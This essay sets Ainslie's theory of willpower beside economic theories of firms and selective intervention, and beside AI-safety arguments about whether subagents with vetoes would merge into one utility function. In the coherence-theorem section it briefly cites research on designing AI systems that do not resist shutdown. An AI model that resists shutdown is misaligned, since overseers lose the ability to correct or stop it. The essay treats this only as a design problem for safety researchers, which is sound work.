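A rule restrains a person only as long as she recognises her lapses. Under temptation, an alcoholic may decide that New Year's Eve doesn't count, then her birthday, then a friend's birthday or Saturdays. Some exceptions are reasonable, but she has to judge them when she most wants to find one. Ainslie thinks the best protection is a bright line, a boundary that leaves little room for argument, such as the one between no cigarettes and one. He reports that most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics do, but only 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep their weight down in the long term. Dieters lack an obvious bright line because they must eat something and no single diet stands out as the right limit. Losing weight may also be harder for physical reasons, so the lack of a bright line may not fully explain the difference.

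Williamson would recognise the difficulty, since a contract is of little use if neither side can tell whether the other has broken it. The unevenness also counts against an inner manager with general authority, who should be able to forbid cake as easily as cigarettes. It doesn't rule one out, though, because managers in firms also find some work harder to monitor than other work.

People can also keep rules too well. A miser who treats every purchase as the start of ruin keeps saving long after he has enough. Scott-Kakures lists compulsion, rigidity, self-deception and a loss of appetite among the side effects that Ainslie attributes to the will. Rules can also lead people to give up on things they want to do. In one of Ainslie's examples, a student loses her nerve when she tries to speak in class. Another failure might make her doubt her courage everywhere, so she protects her other resolutions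 by deciding that she simply can't talk in class. Ainslie compares the build-up of such precedents to the way old economies and bureaucracies become rigid.

The most serious problem with bargaining within a person is that it can collapse. In *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction* (2013), Ainslie describes a severe addict as bankrupt, because she has broken so many promises to herself that she cannot think of one she would believe. He uses this to explain why Alcoholics Anonymous advises people to resolve to stay sober one day at a time, which requires very little trust. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, a 2025 paper that builds on his account, points out that insight alone does not help in such cases. A father who keeps looking at his phone while playing with his child may stop once he sees the pattern, but most smokers already know what smoking does.

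Against these costs, an established rule may take almost no effort to keep. Reuven Dar and colleagues found that Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath feel no urge to smoke that day, although they have strong urges on other days. The same is true of flight attendants during flights. Massin and Gauchot (2021) reply in *Resolve is always effortful* that such people are no longer using resolve but benefiting from a habit that earlier resolve created. Which description is right makes little difference to a comparison of costs, because on both the effort comes early.

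This undermines the assumption in the hunger and thirst example that bargaining has no set-up cost and every conflict requires a new settlement. In that example, an arbiter cost 60 to build and 2 per decision. If a rule costs 80 to establish and nothing to maintain, it costs less than the arbiter once there are more than 10 conflicts, so frequent conflict would favour the rule.

### When would a manager be cheaper?

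A manager could improve on a rule by telling good exceptions from excuses. Suppose a woman whose rule is never to drink has 100 chances to drink in a year, and at 10 of them, such as close friends' weddings, a drink would leave her 20 units better off even in the long run. By following the rule, she misses out on 200 units a year. A manager who judged every occasion correctly would be worth having if each judgement left her worse off by less than 2 units. If only one occasion a year deserved an exception, the limit would be 0.2 units. She could also get much of the benefit without a manager by adding a clear exception for weddings or by letting a friend decide. Letting a friend decide is closer to Williamson's hybrid.

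A manager is therefore most useful when good exceptions are common, valuable and hard to describe in advance. It must also be immune to the temptation it judges. If it valued rewards by the same hyperbolic curve, it would conclude every time that giving in just this once was worth 10 more than resisting.

Ainslie doubts that any part of a person is permanently in control. A man who wants to play an unwise practical joke has to overcome his longer-term interest in keeping his friends, but he also has to stop himself from laughing too early. His interest in playing the joke is the impulse in the first conflict and the controller in the second. This is a good argument against dividing the mind into one planner and a set of doers, but a weaker one against hierarchy in general, since a firm's middle managers also give orders to some people and take them from others.

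Ross thinks bargaining needs more support than Ainslie's account gives it. He argues that real markets are volatile and inefficient unless someone regulates them, and that resolve likewise "requires good government". He suggests that people learn to govern themselves from the rules and roles of their society, for example by imagining themselves as their own boss. Other commentators, Stephen Setman and Daniel Kelly, propose that resolve began as public promising, which put a person's reputation at stake, and later became private. If so, outside enforcement may have helped people acquire their inner agreements. Ainslie finds this plausible but notes that Robinson Crusoe could ration his seed grain with nobody watching.

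Private bargaining also fails at times. In *Willpower is overrated*, Michael Inzlicht and Malte Friese report that people who try to resist temptation in daily life do better than those who don't try, but that in some studies they succeed less than half the time. A weak manager would produce the same results, so these findings can't be used to distinguish bargaining from weak central control.

Bermúdez argues in *Willpower needs tactical skill* that a person needs a skill for detecting when willpower is necessary, selecting a way to resist temptation and monitoring how well it works, which sounds like a manager's job. Ainslie answers that methods of self-control compete for selection as everything else does, according to the reward expected from them. His 2021 article does allow for brief episodes of command, in which a current intention keeps rival options out of attention. He compares this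 to a chairman's power to defer votes, and thinks it cannot last long unless a rule supports it.

Ainslie's theory lets us do without a manager who wants the person to be prudent, but it still depends on more than bargaining. All the options must compete in a common currency of reward, and something must ensure that the highest bid controls the body. If a single mechanism did this, it would be an arbiter by the definition used here, though it would have no aims of its own.

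## Would component drives contract into a single utility function?

Ainslie's interests keep their agreements only because each choice changes what the person expects to choose later. If the parts of a mind could make binding contracts, they might bargain their way to a single set of preferences without a manager to impose it. AI safety researchers have debated this possibility by modelling the parts as subagents, each with its own utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the option with the highest number on average. The debate is about whether the whole mind will end up with a single utility function too.

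### A committee with vetoes

One argument that capable agents must have a utility function is that others could exploit them if they didn't. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she has C, she will pay a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, so she ends up with what she started with, minus three pennies.

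John Wentworth (2019) pointed out in *Why Subagents?* that an agent can lack a utility function without having a cycle like this. Suppose two people share a plain pizza and both must agree to any change. One cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. They will add either topping to a plain pizza and then add the other, but they will never swap one for the other. They never cycle back to an earlier pizza, because they reject every change that makes either of them worse off.

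The pair's joint preferences are incomplete, which is different from indifference. In an example from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, a person has no preference between a career as an accountant and one as a musician, and still has none if the accountant's salary rises by $1. If she had been indifferent, the extra dollar would have made her prefer accounting.

Wentworth argued that a committee with vetoes can represent any cycle-free preferences over a finite set of options if it has enough members. He suggested that human behaviour approximates the choices of such a committee. But even if a committee could produce a person's choices, that does not show that she has one inside her. Similarly, she may have a planner and doers even if a single self could reproduce their choices.

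### The pizza contract

Four years later, Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, reversed the conclusion. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, had persuaded Wentworth that the committee's members would gain by signing contracts, and that these contracts would give the committee a utility function. In their example, John and David share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

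| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Two men sharing a pizza start with cheese and receive three random offers to swap their current topping for another. Either can veto a swap. No utility function describes the pair's choices. They have no joint preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni, so a utility function would have to give all three toppings the same number, even though both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

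The vetoes sometimes leave them with mushroom when they could have had pepperoni. If they have mushroom, John vetoes anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes pepperoni. They could therefore sign a contract in which John agrees not to veto the switch from mushroom to anchovy and David agrees not to veto the switch from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair would then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

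Suppose each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings they don't have. The chances of ending up with each topping, in sixty-fourths, and the average utilities are then:

| Contract | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Only John gives up his veto | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 | 3.34 | 3.16 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
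| John gives up his; David does so with chance 2/3 | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

In the last contract, a random draw at signing decides whether David keeps his veto. The chance of anchovy stays at 9 in 64, and the only change is that a 3 in 64 chance moves from mushroom to pepperoni, which both men prefer. If David keeps his veto, the pair still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, but a utility function can now assign the two equal value.

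With these offers, both men gain even if David gives up his veto for certain, so the draw only divides the gains more equally. In other cases, both men gain only with the draw. If the first offer were twice as likely to be anchovy as mushroom, David would lose by giving up his veto for certain, but both would still gain if he gave it up with a probability of one half.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that this method works whenever a group prefers one option to another but cannot rank a third against either. Giving up one veto makes the third option more common and giving up the other makes it less common, so the members can choose probabilities of giving up each veto that leave the third option exactly as common as before. Preferences with such gaps are therefore unstable, because the members can always gain by signing another contract, and they stop only when a utility function describes what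 the group does.

This would be unity without a manager. The contract gives the pair one ranking to act on, but David still likes anchovy best.

### What the contract takes for granted

John and David need to agree about which offers are likely. If David expects far more chances to go from anchovy to pepperoni than John does, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and suggest that bets or insurance might repair the contract.

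The contract also has to be binding. Once the pair has anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David would want his veto back. Two people could rely on a court or their friendship to enforce the contract, but a mind would need something to block the veto. If that were a mechanism that could override David's signal, the contract would depend on a small amount of hierarchy.

Another difficulty is that John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the next swap when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell reply that a designer, evolution or training might do the thinking ahead and build the result into an agent that doesn't think ahead itself. In that case, the subagents don't need to negotiate, and "contract" is a figure of speech for a change in how they are built.

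Finally, the contract has to be worth more than it costs to arrange. In the example, the randomised contract is worth about 0.09 units per pizza to the two men together. If drawing it up cost them 1 unit, they would need to share at least 11 pizzas to benefit. Wentworth and Lorell teasingly ask economists who say that real markets have no single utility function why they aren't rich, since a broker could arrange the missing contracts and keep a share of the gains. Coase's work suggests that arranging those contracts may cost more than they are worth.

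### Can planning replace the contract?

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) argues that no theorem shows agents must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing something worse than they could have had. Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that will not resist shutdown, so he had a practical reason to answer Wentworth and Lorell.

He replied that John and David lose out because they consider one swap at a time. He proposed a rule called Caprice instead. An agent should reject a sequence of trades if another available sequence would end in something at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. Otherwise it may choose as it likes. Suppose the pair has mushroom and can get pepperoni only by accepting anchovy first. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they should accept the anchovy. They may then keep it or trade it for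 pepperoni, so they avoid the loss without having to rank anchovy against pepperoni.

This works better for one agent with several rankings than for a group of subagents. John gets 2 from mushroom and only 1 from anchovy, so he has good reason to refuse the first swap unless David promises to make the second. A coalition that followed Caprice would still need binding commitments, but not a complete ranking.

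Wentworth objected that agents often don't know which trades they will be offered later. Thornley answered that they can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that pepperoni will follow if the pair accepts the anchovy. Accepting is then worth 1.5 to John, who values mushroom at 2, and 2.75 to David, who values mushroom at 1. Because they disagree, the pair has no preference between the gamble and the mushroom, so Caprice lets them keep the mushroom.

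The strength of this answer depends on how an agent with incomplete preferences should compare gambles. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that such an agent must prefer a gamble that gives it better chances of outcomes it prefers. This principle favours the pizza contract, which moves some of the chance from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else. A rival principle, which they reject, would let the pair decline because, on any particular run of offers, the contract only replaces a topping with one the pair cannot rank against it, so declining never leaves the pair with something it likes less. If Francis and Gustafsson are right, the case for completing preferences is stronger than Thornley allows.

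Thornley also argued that the loss gives an agent no reason to change itself, because an agent that looks ahead can plan around the loss and one that doesn't look ahead won't notice it. This is a good reply to the claim that agents will reason their way to a utility function, but it is weaker against the claim that evolution or training will give them one, because those processes can penalise losses the agent never notices.

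Even then, completing a preference does not always help. In another of Thornley's examples, half the time an agent that chooses A misses out on an improved version of A, and half the time an agent that chooses B misses out on an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability *p*, its chance of missing out is

0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5

whatever the value of *p*, so there is nothing to gain by making it always choose A or always choose B.

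### Petersen's limits on completion

Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality does not require complete preferences, and proposes a rule for choosing without them. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extends that rule to sequences of choices. The agent compares whole plans, rules out any that is worse than another, and picks freely among the rest. It also never chooses anything worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent avoids foreseeable losses and does not pass up sure gains, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

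An agent that kept refusing options worse than those it had given up might gradually acquire a complete ranking. Petersen shows that this process has limits. If the agent discovers that it has more choices to make among the same outcomes, its preferences do not become more complete. New outcomes can close some gaps in the ranking, but not all. If the agent's options fall into three kinds, and it can compare options of the same kind but not of different kinds, it will still choose arbitrarily between at least three options, however many choices it faces. The proof assumes that preferences are transitive and leaves out chance events.

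Wentworth thought this missed the point. Once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as though it had complete preferences that favoured that plan, so it may have completed its preferences at the start. In *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem* (2023), Wentworth distinguishes the preferences an agent reveals through its behaviour from those it feeds into its decision rule. Petersen replied that one choice reveals very little, because an agent that picks B over A today might pick A if it faced the same choice again.

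They are partly describing different kinds of unity. Petersen gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not acquired a lasting preference for hay. If its hunger and thirst worked this way, the mule would follow one plan at a time without having a single utility function.

### Private information and the right to refuse

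So far, every subagent has known what the others want. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller with one object and a potential buyer, each of whom knows only what the object is worth to himself. If the ranges of possible values overlap, and any value within them could occur, no bargaining procedure can satisfy all these conditions:

- Both parties do best by reporting their values honestly.
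- Neither expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the bargain subsidises it.
- They trade whenever the buyer values the object more.

For example, suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best the parties can do is to trade only when the buyer's value is higher by at least 0.25. They can achieve this by each naming a price and splitting the difference if the buyer's is higher. A seller who values the object at 0.4 will ask for about 0.52, and a buyer who values it at 0.6 will offer about 0.48, so they won't trade, although trading would have created a gain of 0.2.

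The damage is limited because the trades that fail are the least valuable ones. In this example, only 9 in 16 worthwhile trades happen, but they provide about 84 per cent of the possible gains. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that the loss is at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Setting the price in advance removes the impossibility if we count only the trades that both sides want at that price. But Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, show that the impossibility returns when the parties trade several units or several kinds of goods.

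Drives might face a similar problem, but only if they have payoffs of their own. Components trained on one shared loss could still agree if their only obstacle were private information. The theorem also assumes that the parties can pay each other, whereas drives would have to trade vetoes or turns.

The theorem bears on the comparison between markets and hierarchies because it depends on traders' right to refuse to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that earlier work had found honest and efficient procedures that needed no subsidy but left some participants expecting to lose. In the example with values between 0 and 1, a seller who values the object at 1 and a buyer who values it at 0 would together expect to lose 1/6 under any such procedure, and would stay out if they could. An authority that made everyone take part could therefore achieve gains that voluntary trade cannot. It would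 still need a way to reward honest reports, which the central executive in Alonso and colleagues' model lacks.

### One authority or many contracts

If each disagreement between subagents needs its own contract, the subagents can remain a coalition with vetoes, make separate contracts, or set up an authority that settles every disagreement. Suppose that each contract costs 4 and the authority costs 60. If settling a disagreement is worth only 3, no contract is worth making, and the authority is worth having only if there are more than 20 disagreements. With fewer, the subagents do best to remain a coalition with vetoes. If settling a disagreement is worth 10, every contract is worth making, but the authority is cheaper once there are more than 15 disagreements.

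This holds only if the authority judges well. If its mistakes reduced the value of each settlement from 3 to 2, it would have to settle more than 30 disagreements to be worth 60.

Incomplete contracts make authority more attractive. John and David's contract covers five toppings, so it does not help if someone offers them artichoke. They could add a clause for each new topping, or let one of them decide about unfamiliar toppings, as Simon's worker lets an employer choose from a range of tasks. Letting one of them decide would give them a decision about every topping, but he might follow his own tastes.

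The same costs could preserve a coalition or lead its members to adopt an arbiter. Wentworth and Lorell show that the members of a coalition can gain by completing their preferences, but to predict whether they will, we would need to know how many disagreements they have and what each method of settling them costs.

### The trouble with a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under plausible-looking conditions, if the subagents form a single utility function, it must be a weighted sum of the subagents' own utility functions. The main conditions are that the group, like its members, maximises expected utility, and that it respects any preference they all share.

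Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, considers this too inflexible. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing ten cakes and each gets one unit of utility per cake. If Alice's weight is 0.51 and Bob's is 0.49, giving Alice everything scores 5.1 and an even split scores 5, so Bob gets nothing. If the weights are equal, every division scores the same, and the smallest bribe could decide who gets the cakes. They could toss a coin for all ten, but an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. The loser would also have a strong reason to break the agreement.

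Critics replied that the example depends on every cake being worth the same. If each extra cake is worth less than the last, equal weights lead to an even split. And if Alice and Bob do value every cake equally, each should welcome a deal that gives all the cakes to whoever turns out to be easier to bake for, since that provides more cakes on average. Another critic argued that rational subagents would reject any arrangement if another was better for all of them, and that weighted sums, with an occasional coin toss to choose the weights, are enough to reach every arrangement they would not reject on these grounds.

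Ngo accepted these points for idealised bargainers. In practice, he replied, Alice would exaggerate how hard it is to bake for her to get better terms, and Bob would abandon the deal once he learned he would get no cake. These are the problems of private information and enforcement again, and they are serious only if the subagents would lie or break promises.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant also rejects the weighted sum, because he thinks a group can reasonably care about fairness across events that might have happened. In his example, Alice wants to move to Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of getting a job in California, which he would love. If Atlanta and Boston were the only options, the couple would pick Boston. But because Bob will probably get the California job, they agree to move to Atlanta if it falls through.

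This violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that adding the same chance of California to both plans should not change which plan is better. To see how it can happen, suppose that Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 4, 2 and 2 to Alice and 2, 5 and 10 to Bob. Instead of adding their expected utilities, the couple multiplies them, which favours plans that leave neither of them with very little:

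| | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 8 |
| Boston | 7 | 10 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 10.8 | 20.2 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 11 | 18 |

The sum favours Boston in both cases, while the product switches to Atlanta once California is a possibility.

One reply is to treat "Boston after losing the California job" as a different outcome from plain Boston, which makes the couple's choices consistent with the axiom. Another is that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, leaving both better off. Garrabrant assumes no adequate compensation is available for such a large decision. That may often be true of drives too, since they have no money. But Garrabrant's solution relies on Bob keeping his word after the job falls through, when he would rather go to Boston.

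### Coalitional agency

In Ngo's alternative, coalitional agency, subagents agree on a decision procedure instead of a utility function. They cannot bargain in advance over every situation, but they can choose a procedure that will work in situations they haven't foreseen. He wants a procedure that each subagent does best by following honestly. The classic example is dividing a cake by letting one person cut and the other choose. The cutter doesn't need to know or trust the chooser, because she can guarantee herself half by cutting evenly.

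He suggests different procedures for different problems. Subagents could settle what to believe through a prediction market, in which those with accurate beliefs gain influence. They could vote on what to value. To choose an action, they could bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward it produces. A subagent that expects a reward of 8 would expect a loss if it won with a bid of 10, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

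The auction exists because a complex plan needs control of many parts of the body at once. Ngo's coalition therefore includes an arbiter, even though the subagents keep their separate goals. He calls the theory vague and tentative, and concedes that such procedures are hard to design and that a group using one may not have beliefs or goals of its own. Under one voting method he favours, which picks a ballot at random, subagents could also take extreme positions to extract concessions.

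One critic doubted that a theory of agents needs coalitions, since a single agent could decide to listen to others and act as their coalition would wish. Ngo compared this to telling economists to ignore companies because individuals could make separate contracts with one another. He pointed out that one personnel policy can govern all dealings within a company, and that we would struggle to understand the politics over that policy by studying each employee alone. Coase would agree that a firm replaces many contracts with fewer. But in his account, the firm does this by giving someone authority to direct the others, whereas Ngo hopes a procedure can do it instead.

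## Why can an arbiter not just step in when needed?

A coalition of subagents could also let its parts run their own affairs and keep an arbiter in reserve, to overrule them only when that improved the result. Williamson called such a policy selective intervention. He argued that firms cannot carry it out, though it sounds better than either a pure coalition or constant command because the arbiter could always do nothing.

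### The firm with no limit

Suppose a carmaker buys the company that supplies its brakes. It tells the brake managers to carry on as before and keep the profits they make, and promises to overrule them only when this brings a net gain. The merged firm then does as well as the two separate firms did when the carmaker leaves the managers alone, and better when it steps in. Merging could therefore never hurt, and the same reasoning would apply to each further supplier until a single firm ran the whole economy.

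Real firms stop growing long before then. Coase's explanation, that managers become overloaded, fails if they are free to leave well-run divisions alone. Economies of scale do not explain it either. A specialist may make brakes cheaply because it sells them to many carmakers. But Williamson (2009), in *The limits of firms*, a reprinted chapter of his 1985 book, points out that any firm buying the specialist could tell it to keep selling to them.

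Selective intervention depends on four promises, which Williamson set out in his Nobel lecture. The carmaker promises to let the brake division keep its profits, to intervene only for a net gain, and to report and share that gain honestly. The division promises to take good care of machines that now belong to the carmaker. None of these promises is self-enforcing, and courts do not hear disputes between divisions of one firm.

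The division's former owner, for example, has sold his machines but still earns the division's profits. He can raise those profits by running the machines hard and leaving the repairs to his successor. The carmaker can send inspectors, but neither firm had that expense before the merger. Head office also sets the price the division receives for its brakes. If it lowers the price by 5 a set and the division makes 100,000 sets, head office gains 500,000 at the division's expense. The division's manager no longer owns the machines, so he cannot refuse the new price and put them to other uses, as an independent supplier could.

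Even a fair-minded head office can weaken incentives, as Williamson argued in the 1985 book. Suppose the brake division develops a better brake after a suggestion from the assembly division. An independent supplier could refuse if its customer asked for a share of the reward. Inside a firm, such a request is harder to refuse, and large differences in pay cause resentment, so head office is likely to share the reward between the divisions. It is likely to share the loss too if the brake fails. The managers deciding whether to develop the brake can foresee both.

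Merged firms therefore tend to pay their division managers mostly by salary. This gives the managers less reason to wear out the machines or worry about the accounts, but also less reason to look for improvements. The weaker incentive to improve helps explain why hierarchy is the most expensive form in Williamson's diagram when assets are not specific. Williamson did allow that the promises might hold if both sides and a "costless arbiter" all knew the same facts.

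Other economists explain the limits of firms differently. Peter Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, notes that Kenneth Arrow emphasised how information moves inside firms. Klein prefers Ludwig von Mises's argument that managers need market prices to calculate what resources are worth.

### An investment that nobody makes

Suppose a division produces 10 and could produce 16 by investing 4 in better methods. An independent firm would keep the extra 6 and come out 2 ahead. But the division expects head office to take the extra 6 half the time, so its expected return is only 3 and it does not invest. The merged firm loses a net gain of 2. The division would invest only if it expected head office to take the gain less than a third of the time. Otherwise, the merger would be worthwhile only if better coordination added more than 2.

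This can happen even if head office is not greedy. Suppose that half the time, another division could turn the extra 6 into 7. Moving it there brings a net gain of 1, so the policy allows it. If the first division invested regardless, the firm would average 16.5 − 4 = 12.5. But the first division would still expect to keep only 3, so it does not invest, and the firm gets 10. If head office could convincingly promise never to intervene, the firm would get 12. Head office could instead promise the first division 6 of the 7, but the division would have to trust that promise too.

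*Solving the "Selective Intervention" Puzzle* (Crémer, 2010) compares several economists' explanations of why head office cannot simply keep its word. Michael Riordan's explanation is that head office controls the accounts. If it owes a division a large reward for good results, it can make the results look worse instead of paying. An independent customer knows less about its supplier's costs but cannot change the supplier's accounts. Merging therefore gives head office better information but makes its promises less believable.

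In Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's 1986 model, a side may fail to invest even when nobody falsifies anything. The two sides cannot specify their investments in a contract, so they invest first and bargain over the gains later. Ownership matters because it determines what each side has if the talks fail. In the example, suppose they split equally whatever they gain by agreeing. If head office owns the machines, the division has nothing to sell elsewhere, so it gets 3, half of the extra 6, and does not invest. If the division owns them and could sell the extra output elsewhere for 4, it gets that 4 plus half of the remaining 2, for a total of 5, so it invests. However, head office then gets only 1, which weakens its own reason to invest. The side whose investment matters more should therefore own the machines.

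Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued that once head office can intervene, its divisions spend time and ingenuity lobbying it. Economists call the resulting waste influence costs. If two divisions each spend 1 on arguing over an intervention that brings a net gain of 1, the firm ends up 1 worse off. A promise to ignore all such arguments would be hard to keep, because sometimes a division has news that makes intervening worthwhile, and by then the divisions have already made their investments, so head office has good reason to listen.

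Crémer argues that in all these explanations, the employer also acts after the contract is made and cannot commit to acting as though the merger had never happened. In older models of contracts, the employer only offers terms, and the employee decides how to respond. After a merger, telling a division to carry on as before does not recreate the old conditions, because its managers now deal with someone who can change the accounts, claim the machines or respond to lobbying.

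A benevolent authority can face the same difficulty. In Crémer's 1995 model, a worker's good results may come from ability or from effort. If her employer sees only the results, she works hard to show that she is able. If he can also observe her ability directly, a bad result does less damage to her reputation, so she has less reason to work hard. Even an employer who never treats her unfairly may therefore get more effort by knowing less.

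### Oticon's internal market

The Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon tried to run a market inside a hierarchy. Its share of the world market had fallen from 15 per cent in 1979 to 7 per cent by the end of 1987. In 1991, its chief executive, Lars Kolind, replaced the departments at its headquarters with what he called a spaghetti organisation. All employees could propose projects and choose which ones to join. Project leaders competed for staff and negotiated their pay. A committee of Kolind and three other managers had to approve each project, but teams were then supposed to manage themselves.

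Oticon halved the time it took to develop products, and its profit margin rose from 1.8 per cent in 1991 to 17.9 per cent in 1994. But *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* (Foss, 2001) describes how the committee often halted projects it had already approved or changed who worked on them. Its members thought a flexible company had to work this way. At a 1995 meeting titled "Take shots at top management!", employees complained that the interruptions seemed arbitrary and that the company was better at starting projects than finishing them. From 1996, Oticon added a layer of management and took back many of the project leaders' powers.

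Foss considers several other explanations for the retreat. Employees joined more projects than they had time for, and leaders lured staff away from one another. About 70 projects were running at any time, but the company kept records of only the 10 to 20 largest. Some teams withheld knowledge because they were competing for resources. Foss thinks better project management could have dealt with the scheduling problems, and that the committee's interventions were most likely the decisive cause.

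This is a plausible reading of one company's history. Foss based it mainly on documents and earlier accounts, and also interviewed Kolind and a personnel manager. The evidence that employees were frustrated is stronger than the evidence that they invested less. Oticon launched the first fully digital hearing aid in 1996, after years of interventions. Foss also accepts that the spaghetti organisation may have been worth adopting for a few years to shake up a bureaucratic company, even if it could not last.

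The new managers examined ideas more carefully before approving them and rarely stopped a project afterwards. Oticon became more hierarchical but intervened less. Foss suggests that extra layers of management can make it easier not to intervene, because the people at the top know less about each project and would have to overrule the managers in between. A chief executive can also choose not to learn the details, or publicly promise not to interfere so that breaking the promise would be embarrassing.

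Companies delegate decisions all the time, so selective intervention, or stepping in only when needed, cannot be strictly impossible. A manager who expects to need his staff's trust may let a bad project continue rather than lose that trust, much as Ainslie's dieter refuses one chocolate to protect her diet. Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, adds that Williamson's comparison relies on courts that make independent firms keep their promises. Where courts work badly, promises may be kept better within a firm than between firms. A mind has no courts, so court enforcement cannot give bargaining between its parts an advantage over an arbiter.

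### When frequent intervention goes with better results

Foss later found evidence that frequent intervention can accompany better performance. With Phillip Nell, Torben Pedersen and Michael Glock, he surveyed 528 units of a large European financial company twice for *Functional Strategy Implementation in Multi-Unit Organizations* (2025). The units belonged to 48 functions, such as IT and personnel, in 13 countries. In functions where people thought headquarters overruled units often, the units were better at carrying out headquarters' strategy.

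Foss's essay *More on Selective Intervention* suggests that people may see frequent intervention as guidance, while rare interventions leave them unsure what head office wants. In the earlier example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of project, and head office always takes the gains from the first kind and never from the second. It still takes the gains half the time, but the division can now safely invest in the second kind, which recovers half of the lost net gain. The predictability of intervention can therefore matter as much as its frequency.

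The study shows an association within one company, which does not establish that intervention caused the better results. Headquarters might intervene most in functions whose strategies it cares most about, and those functions might also get more money and attention. The researchers controlled for differences in structure and demographics, but a survey cannot rule out every such explanation. They also measured only how well units carried out headquarters' strategy, not whether the units developed improvements of their own. The result does not contradict Williamson, because a division that had given up on the investment from 10 to 16 could still follow orders very well.

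### Investment and restraint in a mind

We can only infer how the puzzle would apply to a mind. The closest thing to an investment is learning, since a skill takes practice, energy and connections that could have served another skill. Restraint would mean that the arbiter lets a practised skill run even when it could interfere. In Shefrin and Thaler's model, the planner makes rules to bind the doers, but here a rule would have to bind the planner.

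Overriding a part could discourage it from learning even if it doesn't foresee being overridden. Suppose a module has an old routine worth 14 and tries a new one worth 16. The arbiter lets the old routine run, but half the time it replaces the new one with a safe action worth 10. If the module credits every result to the routine it proposed, it will value the new routine at 13 on average and go back to the old one. As in the firm, a good investment is lost, but here it is lost because the module mistakes which action produced the result.

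The module can avoid this mistake if it receives a record of which action the body performed. It can then ignore the trials in which the arbiter overrode it and learn that the new routine is worth 16, though from half as many trials. It might even learn from the arbiter's action in those trials, as a pupil learns when a teacher guides her hand. Researchers could test whether the record helps in artificial systems by overriding two groups of modules equally often, giving only one group the record, and checking which group abandons good new routines.

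In a neural network, a gate can stop a component from learning. If the gate multiplies the component's output by zero on an example, changing the component's parameters doesn't affect the loss, so training on that example leaves them unchanged. A component that the gate rarely selects may therefore get too little training to improve, and the gate will continue to select it rarely.

Something similar seems to happen in people performing skilled movements. In a 2002 study, the psychologists Sian Beilock, Thomas Carr and two colleagues asked experienced golfers to putt while either listening for a particular tone or attending to their own swing. The golfers putted less accurately when they attended to their swing. In a second experiment, experienced footballers dribbled a ball more slowly with their right foot when they attended to that foot than when they listened for a word. Novices did better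 when they attended to the foot, as did the experienced players when using their weaker left foot.

These results fit the idea that an arbiter should supervise a new skill and leave a practised one alone. Beilock and Carr had also found in 2001 that experienced golfers remembered less about individual putts than novices did, except when they used an oddly shaped putter. The experienced golfers resemble the chief executive who avoids learning the details of a project, though poor memory of a putt is only indirect evidence that a golfer paid little attention to it.

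However, Beilock and Carr did not design these experiments to test selective intervention, and they found a different kind of harm. In Williamson's argument, a division invests less because it does not trust head office's promise not to interfere later. The golfers had already acquired their skill, and attention disrupted it while they were using it, as a clumsy manager might disrupt a competent division. Another experiment in the 2001 study is a little closer to Williamson's case, because it varied the conditions in which people learned. Those who had practised putting in front of a camera did not get worse under pressure, while those who had practised without one did. People may adapt to scrutiny if it is present from the start, as the units of the financial company may have adapted to frequent intervention.

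### An arbiter with nothing to gain

Much of the puzzle disappears if the arbiter has no interests of its own, because an arbiter that gains nothing from a module's success has no reason to take the proceeds or falsify the record. But this may not be enough. In Crémer's model, the able worker cares about her own effort, and the employer still acts after she has chosen how hard to work, so the modules must also have no separate payoffs.

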